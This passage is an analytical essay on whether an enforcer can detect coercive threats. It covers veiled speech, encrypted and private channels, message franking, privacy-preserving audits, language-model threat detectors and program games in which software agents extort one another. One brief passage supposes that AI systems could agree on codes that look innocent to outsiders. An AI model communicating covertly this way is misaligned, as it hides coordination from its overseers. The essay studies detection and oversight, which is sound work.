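So far the enforcer has started from the same credence as Bob. If it starts from a different one, the same evidence will lead it to a different final credence. Suppose the enforcer has watched a great many strangers and thinks that only one in 100,000 would do what Bob fears. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 raises its credence to only about 0.1%, so it sees no reason to open a file. Another target, who has been robbed before and starts at 1%, ends up just above 50% on the same evidence. Bob, the enforcer and this other target may all reason perfectly and still disagree, because they started from different credences.

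The enforcer therefore needs Bob's prior beliefs, those he held before the evidence came in, to predict whether he will pay, but it shouldn't use them to judge Alice. If Bob is so fearful that he starts at 20%, he may hand $1,000 to any stranger who seems short of money. An enforcer that used his prior would then detect a threat from somebody who had never thought of harming him. The detection argument requires the enforcer to use "the same beliefs" for both purposes, but a target's unreasonable beliefs only help predict what he will do.

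People can also share a prior and an observation and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about how the observation came about. In an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, two people see the same noisy measurement of a quantity, but one thinks the errors average out to zero and the other thinks the measurement comes out too high by a fixed amount. Similarly, Bob may know from years of dealing with Alice that she goes quiet before she attacks someone. If the enforcer thinks her silence is only twice as likely before an attack as at other times, its credence rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, while Bob's rises to 10%. To share Bob's information in the relevant sense, the enforcer would have to know how he interprets her silence.

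The threshold depends on the target's values through *h* and *c*. Suppose Alice threatens to burn Bob's notebook unless he pays her $1,000. The notebook was his mother's, and he would give $10,000 to keep it, so his threshold is 0.1, as with the button. A dealer would pay only $5 for it, and someone who valued it at that price would see no reason to pay Alice even if she were certain to burn it. An enforcer with a copy of every message between them might therefore see only a man overpaying for an old notebook. Baumann mentions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that threats may target rare values to which most people are indifferent. An enforcer with ordinary values is most likely to overlook these threats.

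Complying may also cost Bob more than the sum Alice demands. Baumann notes that giving in can encourage others to make threats. If Bob expects that paying $1,000 will lead to another $2,000 of demands later, *c* is $3,000 and his threshold rises to 0.3. He will then refuse in cases where an enforcer that looked only at the ransom would expect him to pay.

An enforcer could ask its likely targets to register what they care about, but this would be risky because threateners could also use the register to choose their threats. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann suggests hiding or misrepresenting one's values as a defence, since a threatener who doesn't know what the target minds losing can't choose the most effective threat. This defence also makes it harder for the enforcer to recognise any threats the target still receives.

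### False alarms

Threats are rare among the interactions an enforcer sees when it watches a whole population, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 interactions contain threats, and a detector catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent interactions. It catches 990 threats and misses 10, but it also flags 9,990 innocent interactions, so only about 9% of its 10,980 alarms are real.

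These numbers are invented, but they match the earlier ones closely. A flag from this detector is 99 times as likely for a threat as for an innocent interaction. That likelihood ratio is slightly below the 111 that Bob needed before he would pay, so even a detector this good leaves the enforcer slightly less sure of a threat than a target who has just enough evidence to give in. For 95% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 990 threats, the detector could wrongly flag only about 52 innocent interactions, or one in 19,000.

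If the ban works, a smaller share of the alarms will be real. If deterrence cuts the number of threats from 1,000 to 100, the same detector finds 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real. If there were 10,000 threats, half of the alarms would be real.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the enforcer runs all 10,980 flagged interactions past another detector with the same error rates, about 980 threats and 100 innocent interactions would remain, so nearly 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. A third independent check would raise this to 99.9%, but the three checks together would miss about 30 of the original 1,000 threats. Detectors that use the same messages and the same assumptions about what people fear will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second one adds much less. To get independent evidence, the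 enforcer would probably need another source, such as Alice's preparations or what Bob says when someone asks him.

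## Can a threat be plain to its target and unprovable to anyone else?

An enforcer that holds a signed letter from Alice can prove what she demanded. She can avoid this by making a veiled threat, one whose words or acts also have an innocent reading. For example, a gang member might admire a shop and remark that it would be a shame if something happened to it. A police officer at the counter hears the same remark as the shopkeeper and may suspect the same thing. The shopkeeper pays, but the officer can't prove in court that the remark was a threat.

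*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) presents a model of why people speak indirectly. Its main example, a bribe, needs some changes before it fits a threat.

### A driver, an officer and a bribe

An officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver would pay to avoid a ticket, but he doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing, offer $50 outright, or remark that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here. Suppose that a ticket costs him $200, an arrest for bribery costs him $2,000, and half of all officers are honest.

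| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 (ticket) | $200 (ticket) | $200 |
| Offers $50 openly | $50 (bribe) | $2,000 (arrest) | $1,025 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 (bribe) | $200 (ticket) | $125 |

The hint wins here because the table assumes that corrupt officers always act on it and honest officers never do. The general model drops that assumption. Let *n* be the share of officers who are honest, and let *b*, *t* and *a* be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. For a given wording, let *C* be the chance that a corrupt officer takes the money and *H* the chance that an honest one makes an arrest. Both rise as the wording gets more direct. The driver's expected cost is

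*n*[*aH* + *t*(1 − *H*)] + (1 − *n*)[*bC* + *t*(1 − *C*)].

If both kinds of officer respond to every wording the same way, so *H* always equals *C*, hinting is never the best choice. The cost then changes at a constant rate as the wording gets more direct, so it is lowest at one of the two extremes. The driver should keep quiet if the share of honest officers is above (*t* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), and otherwise make the plainest offer he can. With the figures above, this threshold is about 8%.

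Hinting is worthwhile when corrupt officers act on vaguer words than honest ones do. Under the formula, a hint is better than silence when (1 − *n*)(*t* − *b*)*C* is greater than *n*(*a* − *t*)*H*. In this example, a corrupt officer must be more than twelve times as likely to take the hint as an honest officer is to make an arrest over it.

Pinker and colleagues think such differences are realistic. An honest officer may be as sure as a corrupt one about what the driver meant, but some innocent drivers make the same remark, and a failed arrest could lead to a charge of false arrest. The driver can also approach the subject gradually, perhaps by praising the police and then asking about their benevolent fund, and watch how the officer reacts before going further.

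### When the listener is the target

The driver has one listener, who is either an accomplice or an enforcer. Alice has to worry about both Bob, the target, who certainly dislikes what she wants, and a separate enforcer, who may or may not find out what she said. Let *s* be the chance that the enforcer learns her exact words and *F* the fine for a proven threat. Suppose again that she keeps Bob's $1,000 even if she pays the fine.

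| What Alice does | Bob | The enforcer | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Pays nothing | Has nothing to punish | $0 |
| Threatens him plainly | Pays | Fines her if it learns her words | $1,000 − *sF* |
| Makes a veiled threat | Pays | Cannot prove a threat | $1,000 |

The last row does not contain *s*. If the enforcer reads everything Bob reads, *s* is 1. A fine of a little over $1,000 then makes the plain threat unprofitable, but no fine deters the veiled one.

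This works only if Bob acts on weaker evidence than the enforcer does, as he usually will. He will pay if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. If he believes that a threat would mean a 50% chance of her pressing it, and an innocent remark no chance, he will pay once he is 20% sure that her remark was a threat. If her words leave listeners between 20% and 95% sure, Bob will pay, but a court that has to be 95% sure will acquit her. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) illustrates the bribery case with a much narrower range, from 80% for the corrupt officer to 99% for the honest one.

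Veiling a threat has drawbacks for Alice. Bob has to work out how much she wants and by when, and it is hard to convey "$1,000 by Friday" in a remark that sounds innocent. He may also miss the hint or pretend to have missed it. If that happens 40% of the time, and she then lets the matter drop, the veiled threat earns her $600 on average. She will prefer a plain threat as long as *sF* is below $400. An enforcer that gets better at reading messages should therefore expect fewer plain threats and more hints, but the improvement is still useful because hints earn Alice less.

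Veiled speech also makes it harder for Alice to commit herself. A plain threat creates what Pinker and colleagues call common knowledge, meaning that Alice knows Bob understood, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. After a hint, Bob may be sure what she meant while she remains unsure whether he understood. If he does nothing, she cannot tell whether he is defying her or missed the threat, just as she could not tell when her letter might have been lost.

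### Experiments on veiled requests

In Lee and Pinker's first experiment, 114 people recruited online read short stories and chose the words a character would be most likely to use. In one story, a professor wants to threaten a brilliant student with the loss of a fellowship worth over $30,000 a year unless she works in his lab. She knows that he advises the committee that awards it. Two of the five wordings offered were indirect, and 86% of participants chose one of those. The figure was 58% for a bribe and 91% for a sexual advance.

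When a new employee only needed help with a report, between 21% and 34% of participants expected him to be indirect, even when he was asking a senior near-stranger for several hours of work. People asking for a large favour tend to be deferential, but they still say what they want, so politeness is a poor explanation for the professor's hints.

The second experiment tested whether people adjust their wording to the odds. Harvard undergraduates imagined being stopped by traffic police in eight counties of a fictional country, and divided 100 points among four ways of offering a bribe. The analysis included 23 of them. They favoured vaguer wording as the share of honest officers rose, and plainer wording when a ticket cost nearly as much as the fine for bribery. They also thought that, for all three veiled wordings, an honest officer was less likely to arrest them than a corrupt officer was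 to take the money, as the model requires. But they stayed fairly vague even when every officer was corrupt, which the financial costs in the model do not explain.

In the third experiment, 31 undergraduates estimated how certain the characters would be of each other's meaning. All but one thought an officer would be 100% certain what the driver meant by "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?" For the most obvious hint, the typical answer was 99%. A court that certain would surely convict, yet the participants thought a jury would be less likely to convict the driver if he hinted, and a disciplinary board less likely to punish the professor if he veiled his threat.

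In Lee and Pinker's study, participants thought that a friend who heard about the sexual advance afterwards would be more certain of the man's meaning than the woman he had addressed. The other stories showed a similar trend. Lee and Pinker had expected the opposite, that hints would become less clear in the retelling. If the result is right, it is encouraging for an enforcer, because an outsider who learns the words loses little by not having been there. However, the order of the questions may have contributed to the result. Participants first judged the hearer's certainty, then read an instruction to assume that the speaker really had meant the hint, and then judged the outsider's certainty.

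Nobody in these experiments received a real threat, and Lee and Pinker compared willing and unwilling listeners only for bribes and sexual advances. The main support for a wide gap between Bob's threshold and the court's is therefore the arithmetic above.

### Threat, warning or offer?

Even if the enforcer knows exactly what Alice said and what she will do, it may still have to decide whether she made a threat.

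A warning differs from a threat in who would cause the harm. An electrician who tells a shopkeeper that his wiring could start a fire is giving a warning, because the electrician would not start the fire himself. Under Nozick's conditions, a coercer has to convey that he will bring about the harm himself, so a gang that talks only about how easily old shops burn is disguising its threat as a warning. To recognize the threat, an enforcer needs to know who is likely to light the fire, which he can't learn from the gang's words alone.

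Offers are harder to separate from threats because the two have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in both, one party will bring something about if and only if the other does a certain thing. A man who says "Your money or your life" in an alley is committing robbery, but a drug company that says it may be making a life-saving offer.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to check whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning how things would have been without the proposal. A robber who will hurt his victim if she keeps her valuables is making a threat, because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays is making an offer, because the customer had no holiday to begin with.

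Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but one of his own examples shows that this is ambiguous. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. An enforcer with a complete record of what the owner said and did could not determine from it which comparison to make.

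When the predicted and moral baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr thought that if preferences matter in those cases, they should matter in all of them. This seems to go too far. Most customers would prefer free electricity, and on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would apparently be coercing them.

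Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* relies on rights instead. It counts a proposal as a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could perhaps reasonably refuse to commit murder.

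Alice's button easily meets both parts of the test. Blackmail is harder to fit. Treacy threatened to send photographs to Mrs X's husband. If he was free to send them without demanding anything, it is hard to say that sending them would have left her worse off than she ought to be. Under English law, the question is whether the demand was unwarranted. An enforcer using Wertheimer's test would first need an agreed account of everyone's rights, but parties in conflict often disagree about those rights.

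Some of the evidence may also lie outside the exchange. David Zimmerman considered a case in which an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for barely enough to live on, after preventing the islander from building a boat and leaving. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the islander could have had without that interference, and would call it coercive. An enforcer who read only the job offer would see an ordinary offer of a wage that is better than nothing, and would not learn about the interference.

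### Demands that nobody put into words

Courts do convict people for veiled threats. Digestible Notes' *Burglary and blackmail cases* summarises the leading English example, *R v Collister and Warhurst* (1955). Two police officers implied to a man that he faced prosecution for an offence. They arranged to meet him the next day and told him they would report the offence only if he failed to turn up. At the meeting, one officer asked the man whether he had anything for him, and the man handed over £5. The officers appealed against their blackmail convictions, arguing that they had made no demand. The court upheld the convictions, ruling that conduct and circumstances can imply a demand.

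A recording of the second meeting would have contained little more than a vague question. The demand is clear only to someone who knows that the officers had raised the possibility of prosecution and made their silence depend on the meeting.

The Court of Appeal relied on *Collister* in *Lambert, R. v* (2009), in which a man pressed a grandmother to give her grandson money that the grandson owed him. The judges remarked that the more "suave and gentle" a request is, the more sinister it may be in the circumstances. The principle is older than *Collister* and applies outside England. A Kenyan appeal judgment published by judy.legal quotes *R v Studer*, an English decision of 1915, for the rule that a demand "may be in the language of a request". The Kenyan judgment also treats whether a demand was made as purely a question of fact.

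These rulings let a court interpret words as the target did, in light of the surrounding events. That makes many veiled threats provable, but the standard of proof stays the same, and someone still has to prove the circumstances. A police officer's power is common knowledge, but if Alice's remark is frightening only because of something she once did to Bob in private, Bob will probably have to tell the court about it.

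### Language models as detectors

Automated detection has had little testing on this kind of speech. In the surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, the language model first looks for only one unusual type of threat, in which the threatener will burn its own banknotes unless it gets its way. The model identifies whether the text contains a coercive threat, what the threat is, whether it involves burning money, and whose money would burn. It reports a detection only if every answer matches that type of threat.

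GPT-4 wrote the 101 test scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most. Every scenario has an ordinary version, a money-burning version and a version with a pointless threat. In one, a fraudulent company phones a restaurant owner and threatens to spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the money-burning version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Another 1,216 scenarios described situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Some of these used the word "threat" to mean a danger, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash.

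The paper reports only the models' final responses, with no separate accuracy figure for detection. The models responded to money-burning threats much as they usually responded to ordinary threats. That would be unlikely if the detection step had missed many money-burning threats, because the models were told to ignore threats that do not harm the user. GPT-3.5 was an exception, since it often refused to do the next step, which left only 55 usable scenarios.

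In the scenarios without threats, the method changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5% at most. This is weaker evidence about false alarms, because a model that wrongly reported a threat could still leave the text unchanged at the next step and then respond as usual.

The test scenarios are also much clearer than a real veiled threat. The text usually states the demand, the harm and the connection between them, and someone who mentions burning their own banknotes is unlikely to be doing so innocently. The researchers prepared subtler versions, but none of the published results use them. In one, a businessman who wants a city contract tells the mayor that "someone may find it interesting to start a little investigation".

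The baseline problem also affects the examples the researchers gave the models. They labelled "I'll hire the best lawyers to make sure you pay" as a coercive threat, but somebody collecting a genuine debt could say it. They gave the same label to a plan to spend $800 on ruining a woman's reputation. The plan contains no demand, and their own instructions elsewhere class harm without a demand as an attack, not a threat. In a third example, an airline will cancel a route unless an airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. On Wertheimer's test this is ordinary bargaining if the airline is free to choose its routes.

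Such labels did little harm in a study of whether models respond the same way to two kinds of threat. But an enforcer would have to settle these cases before it could measure its detector's accuracy.

The study tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones would probably understand hints better. But if innocent people make a remark just as often in the same circumstances, the remark is not evidence of a threat, however good the detector is.

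## What if the threat travels by a channel the enforcer cannot read?

When a threat is veiled, the enforcer has Alice's words but is unsure what they mean, whereas with a private channel it may not even have the words. Alice might whisper her demand to Bob in the street, where nobody records it. She might send an encrypted message, which the enforcer can copy but not read. Or she might make the threat in public, in words whose meaning depends on something only she and Bob know.

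Suppose Alice advertises in the local paper: "Blue bicycle for sale, $1,000, must go by Friday." Last year she wiped out the savings of a man who rode a blue bicycle, and Bob is the only other person who knows it was her. The advertisement may be strong enough evidence of a threat to make Bob pay. Other readers see an advertisement for a bicycle and learn nothing about Alice from it. A remark that it would be a shame if someone's shop burned down would at least make an outsider suspicious. AI systems could agree on similar codes that look like ordinary text to everyone else.

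If the threat is whispered, the enforcer lacks the data that Bob received. With the encrypted message and the advertisement, the enforcer may have the same data as Bob but lack the key or the story of the bicycle. The detection argument requires the enforcer to share Bob's information, including whatever he used to understand the message.

### Reading the target's copy

Encryption hides a message from whoever carries it, but the recipient has to be able to read it. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes encryption in transit, which protects data on its way to a company's servers, from end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the authorised recipients have the keys. With end-to-end encryption, the company that delivers Alice's message can't read it, but Bob must be able to read it for it to frighten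 him. An enforcer that searched his phone would find the threat in plain text. If it could also search his memory, it would find the whisper and the meaning of the blue bicycle.

This reply rescues the detection argument in principle, but the enforcer now needs access to the targets, because watching communications achieves little if it can't read them. It can mostly only ask a person what he remembers, and he may refuse to answer, but it could inspect an AI agent's stored records, if there are any. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) describes a cloud service that processes personal data on sealed hardware. Google says that even its own staff cannot see the data, and the service discards the inputs and results when the user's session ends. If Bob's AI assistant ran on a service like this and received a threat there, the only remaining copy might be on Bob's own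 device.

### Proving who sent the message

Bob can show the enforcer a threatening message on his phone, but he could have typed it himself. Message franking, which Facebook introduced, deals with this problem. When Alice sends an encrypted message, her app attaches a commitment, a code that fits only that message but reveals nothing about it. The platform stamps the commitment with a secret key. To report the message, Bob gives the platform the text and the means of opening the commitment, and the platform checks that they match. In a sound scheme, Bob can't report anything that Alice didn't send, and he can report any message from her that he can read.

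The 2023 survey *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* notes that under this arrangement Alice can no longer deny to the moderator that she sent the message, though she can still deny it to outsiders who lack the moderator's key.

One proven message may not be enough to identify a threat. Suppose Alice wrote, "Then I'll press it." This is a threat if Bob had just written "I'm not paying you," and harmless if he had written "The doorbell is stiff." With ordinary franking, Bob could leave out his own message and nobody would know. In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) extend franking to whole conversations. The platform counts the messages each person has sent and received, and stamps the current counts on every sending and receipt. Bob can then report any part of the conversation, including his own messages. The enforcer sees the order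 of the reported messages, what each person had received before writing, and how many messages are missing from the report, but it can't read the missing ones.

The scheme has mathematical proofs of its security, but it works only on a platform that agrees to run it. A threatener can use another platform or speak to the target privately.

Kamara and colleagues conclude that user reports and metadata analysis, such as looking at who contacted whom and when, are the detection methods most likely to preserve users' privacy and security. They find that other proposals for detecting content undermine the main guarantees of end-to-end encryption. Metadata could show that a stranger wrote to Bob an hour before he sent her $1,000, which would give the enforcer a reason to ask him about it.

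### What access costs

User reports expose only the conversations that somebody chooses to report. To find other threats, an enforcer would have to search the records of everyone who might be a target. If its staff opened every conversation that the detector in the earlier example flagged, they would read about ten innocent ones for each threat they found.

Each of those conversations would contain much more than the enforcer needed. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem: it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others. Someone who shows a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card. Early message franking had the same problem, according to *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* (2022), because a user who reported one abusive message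 could expose the whole session. Later designs let the victim choose what to disclose.

Giving the enforcer access also makes the records less secure. Once Bob has handed over a copy, he has no technical means of controlling what happens to it, and a thief could steal the records from either of them. Treacy, the English blackmailer, needed compromising photographs of one woman. A thief who stole the enforcer's collection would have everyone's private messages and could write thousands of letters like his. The messages would also show what each person most fears losing.

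The worst danger may be the enforcer itself. It would know what Bob values, what he can afford and what he has never told his family. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer brought in to prevent misuse of information could also misuse it, and is better informed than the other parties. The two policemen convicted in *Collister* extorted money with little more than the power to prosecute. A corrupt official with Bob's messages could make many more kinds of threat. Bob could hardly report the official to the official's own office, which would have all the information it needed to detect the threat but no intention of acting on it.

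### Checking one fact without seeing the rest

Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce precise rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. The equivalent here would be a program that searched Bob's messages and reported to the enforcer only whether it had found a likely threat. Such a search would probably need all five components of their framework.

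| Component | General meaning | In a search of Bob's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data without seeing it | The program reads the messages, but the enforcer's staff do not |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the data | The answer reveals little else about Bob |
| Input verification | The data come from the right source | Franking shows that Alice sent the messages |
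| Output verification | The processing ran correctly | Bob and the enforcer can both check that nobody altered the program |
| Flow governance | Those with a stake in the data can be sure that nobody will change how it is used | The enforcer cannot ask a new question without, say, a court's consent |

Several technologies can provide input privacy. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, but it needs a lot of computing power. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

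A program like this could search years of Bob's records for a blue bicycle without anyone reading them, so it might help with public messages that have a private meaning. It couldn't find a whisper that left no record. Its alarms also couldn't justify a punishment on their own, because most of them would probably be false. Someone would still have to read the flagged conversations or question Bob, but nobody would read the rest.

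An enforcer that could choose its own questions would soon know a lot about Bob without reading a single message, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic" and could help a malevolent actor manipulate people. The tools can restrict an enforcer to the agreed questions, but people still have to agree on which questions are safe to ask.

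By 2026, parts of this were working in another field, AI evaluation. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests in which Google could not see the examiners' questions and the examiners could not see the inner workings of Google's model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts, inside secure enclaves on Google's cloud. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that let each side submit confidential material and approve what would run. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work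 with OpenMined on similar methods, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026).

OpenMined has also worked with private data about people. In one project, described in *OpenMined: Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, outside researchers got accurate answers from a dataset without learning about the individuals in it.

A search for threats would be harder than any of the pilots, because the companies and evaluators in those took part willingly and had agreed on what to test. Keeping the test secret is also more awkward when the data belong to a private person. The enforcer would want to hide its test from Alice, who could otherwise word her threats to evade it. But if it hides the test from Bob as well, he can't tell whether the program is looking for threats against him or for his secrets. An independent body could inspect the test, but Bob would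 then have to trust that body.

### Investigating conduct instead of messages

An enforcer that can't read a threat may still be able to investigate the dealings behind it. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies threats that only the target sees. In one of its examples, some Airbnb hosts switched guests to worse accommodation at the last minute and then wrote scathing reviews of anyone who asked for a refund. TripAdvisor and Etsy both forbid extortion through reviews but acknowledge that they can do little about threats made outside their own messaging systems.

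In the model, one guest stays with a long series of hosts, and each stay has three steps.

1. The host decides how much work to do and commits himself to a rule linking his review to what the guest pays. Only the guest sees the work and the rule.
2. The guest decides how much to pay, and only she and the host see the payment.
3. The host posts the review that his rule requires, and everyone sees it.

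Suppose a good stay is worth $100 to the guest and costs the host $50 of work, and a bad review costs the guest $60 because later hosts treat her worse. If lazy hosts made no threats, the system would work. The guest would pay a diligent host $50 to avoid the bad review, and she would pay a lazy host nothing, because his review would be the same whether or not she paid.

But a lazy host can demand $49 for a good review, and she will pay it, since refusing costs her $60. He keeps the $49, while a diligent host only covers his costs, so every host does better by being lazy. The guest then has no good stays to look forward to, so a bad review costs her nothing and she stops paying anyone. Barron and Guo prove that this collapse is the only equilibrium of their basic model, meaning the only outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently. An enforcer that counted extortion payments would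 find none, even though the possibility of extortion had destroyed all cooperation.

In a more realistic version, making a threat costs some hosts more than others. The cost might come from moving to an unofficial messaging service or from the risk of getting caught. In the outcome that is best for the guest, hosts extort her if their cost is less than the payment, and the others work. She pays both groups the same amount, so her payments don't reveal which hosts threatened her. Watching the official channel still helps because it raises the cost of making a threat, so fewer hosts are willing to make one.

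Barron and Guo find that investigating the guest's payments usually does no good, because it shows whether she paid but not whether the host deserved it. It can help when the guest is exactly indifferent between paying and refusing, since she can then pay diligent hosts and refuse lazy ones. In their 2019 draft, perfect information about payments restores full cooperation in this way. According to the published paper, this works with imperfect information only under strict conditions, and the guest must sometimes be punished even when everyone has behaved well.

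Investigating the host's work is more useful. Suppose an inspection passes 90% of diligent hosts and 20% of lazy ones, and the result arrives after the guest has paid. A bad review costs the guest $80 if the host passes, but everyone ignores it if he fails. A diligent host can demand up to $72, which is 90% of $80, and a lazy one only $16. The diligent host keeps $22 after doing $50 of work, which is more than the $16 he could get by being lazy. The cost of a bad review could fall to about $71 before hosts stopped working, but the guest would still pay about $64 for work that costs $50. The extra $14 is what a lazy host could extort from her because the inspection sometimes passes him by mistake.

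The inspection has to be hard for the guest to manipulate, because she would gain from faking evidence that the host was lazy. Her word alone is weak evidence for the same reason. The 2019 draft shows that letting her report publicly does not restore cooperation, because she would claim extortion every time if doing so reduced her punishment.

Message franking could prove what the host wrote to her, but even that might not show whether he is an extortionist. A diligent host and an extortionist may send her the same message, because both post a bad review if she doesn't pay. The difference is that the extortionist did not do the work.

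A lasting relationship between guest and host can also deter extortion. Suppose they will deal with each other again, and being on good terms is worth $20 more to each of them than being on bad terms. They can follow a custom in which the relationship sours if the guest refuses to pay a diligent host or pays a lazy one, and otherwise stays good. A diligent host can then demand $20 more than the review alone would get him, and a lazy host $20 less. A lazy host who is paid also loses the $20 that good terms are worth to him. Together, these effects make diligence worth up to $60 to the host, three times the value of staying on good terms.

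Alice's threat to press the button required no work that anyone could inspect, but the enforcer can still check whether Bob owed her the money. The bank record of his payment doesn't settle this, and payment records usually don't help in the model either. If Alice says the money was rent, the enforcer would learn more by checking whether she owns a flat and Bob lives in it.

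## What if the target works out the threat without being told?

A shopkeeper who has watched a gang burn down two other shops may start leaving out money for the gang before anyone asks him to. He knows what the gang wants and what it does to people who refuse. This is an inferred threat, one the target works out from what he knows of the threatener, and it meets the knowledge condition as well as a written threat would. But the gang has sent him no message, plain or veiled, so an enforcer has nothing to intercept or interpret.

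### Anticipated reactions

Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to measure power. In 1937 Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", and he returned to it in *Man and His Government* (1963). People adjust their behavior to how they think the powerful would react, so power can have an effect without anyone using it.

An observer who counts orders and punishments will miss this kind of power. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, criticized the political scientist Robert Dahl on this point. Dahl's definition required some positive action by the powerful person and a demonstrable connection between that person and the one influenced. Nagel argued that these conditions exclude anticipated reactions, and he proposed a definition that includes them. According to Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*,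 this is why Nagel built his theory on the target's expected utility. That utility depends on how likely the target thinks a penalty is and how much he would mind it, and these also determine whether Bob pays Alice.

Investigators can just as easily see power where there is none. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to like. Congress passes them all, and a careless investigator concludes that the president controls Congress, when he is actually adjusting to it. An enforcer could make the same mistake about Alice and Bob. If Bob has agreed to everything Alice ever asked, she may have frightened him or asked only for things he was glad to give.

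Bachrach and Baratz held that power requires clear communication, but nobody communicates a demand in their best example of people staying silent. The school administrators of a small American town kept serious grievances to themselves. They knew about the town's rural values, its habit of settling everything unanimously and how few of its leaders were professionals, so they expected trouble if they spoke up. Bachrach and Baratz add that the leaders might cause this trouble indirectly and unconsciously. A target can therefore be right to expect harm from people who have not planned any.

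One objection to studying such cases is that a complaint nobody makes is not an event, so nobody can observe it. Bachrach and Baratz reply that an investigator can still observe the grievance and the arrangements that keep it quiet. An enforcer could apply this by looking for agents that have good reason to complain but don't. Another objection is that explaining why people comply requires mind-reading. Bachrach and Baratz answer that courts infer intent from behaviour and a careful observer can do the same. This helps an enforcer less, because intent is hard to prove even when the threatener has done something, and here it may have done nothing.

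The target may not know why he complied either. Bachrach and Baratz describe an ambitious young man who unhappily obeys his rich uncle. He may admire wealthy men, or he may think he must obey to inherit, and with motives this mixed he may be unable to say honestly which one moved him. If so, an enforcer that could read all his thoughts would find the same confusion.

Samuel and Zelditch list four ways in which people come to expect things of the powerful: direct dealings with them, reports from others, experience of similar people, and traditions they grow up with. An enforcer might need all four to know what the shopkeeper knows. Samuel and Zelditch also think that power becomes less visible as it becomes established. Stated demands, threats and penalties grow rarer, while the same resources produce more compliance. They present this as an intuition from their own observations and offer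 no measurements for it when setting out the problem. If they are right, an enforcer that sees fewer threats each year can't tell from the count whether its ban is working or the gang has gained more control over the street.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might be able to look up what others would do, whereas people have to guess. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes Schelling as writing in 1956 that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice". In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized such commitments as program games, in which each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

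The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes Tennenholtz's solution, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) explains that, in two-player games generally, programs like this can sustain any outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the other punished it as harshly as possible.

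Outcomes of that kind include extortion. Suppose Alice and Bob play the button game through programs.

- Alice's program reads Bob's. If Bob's program will pay her $1,000, hers does nothing, and otherwise it presses the button.
- Bob's program reads Alice's. If hers contains a rule to press unless he pays, his program pays, and otherwise it keeps the money.

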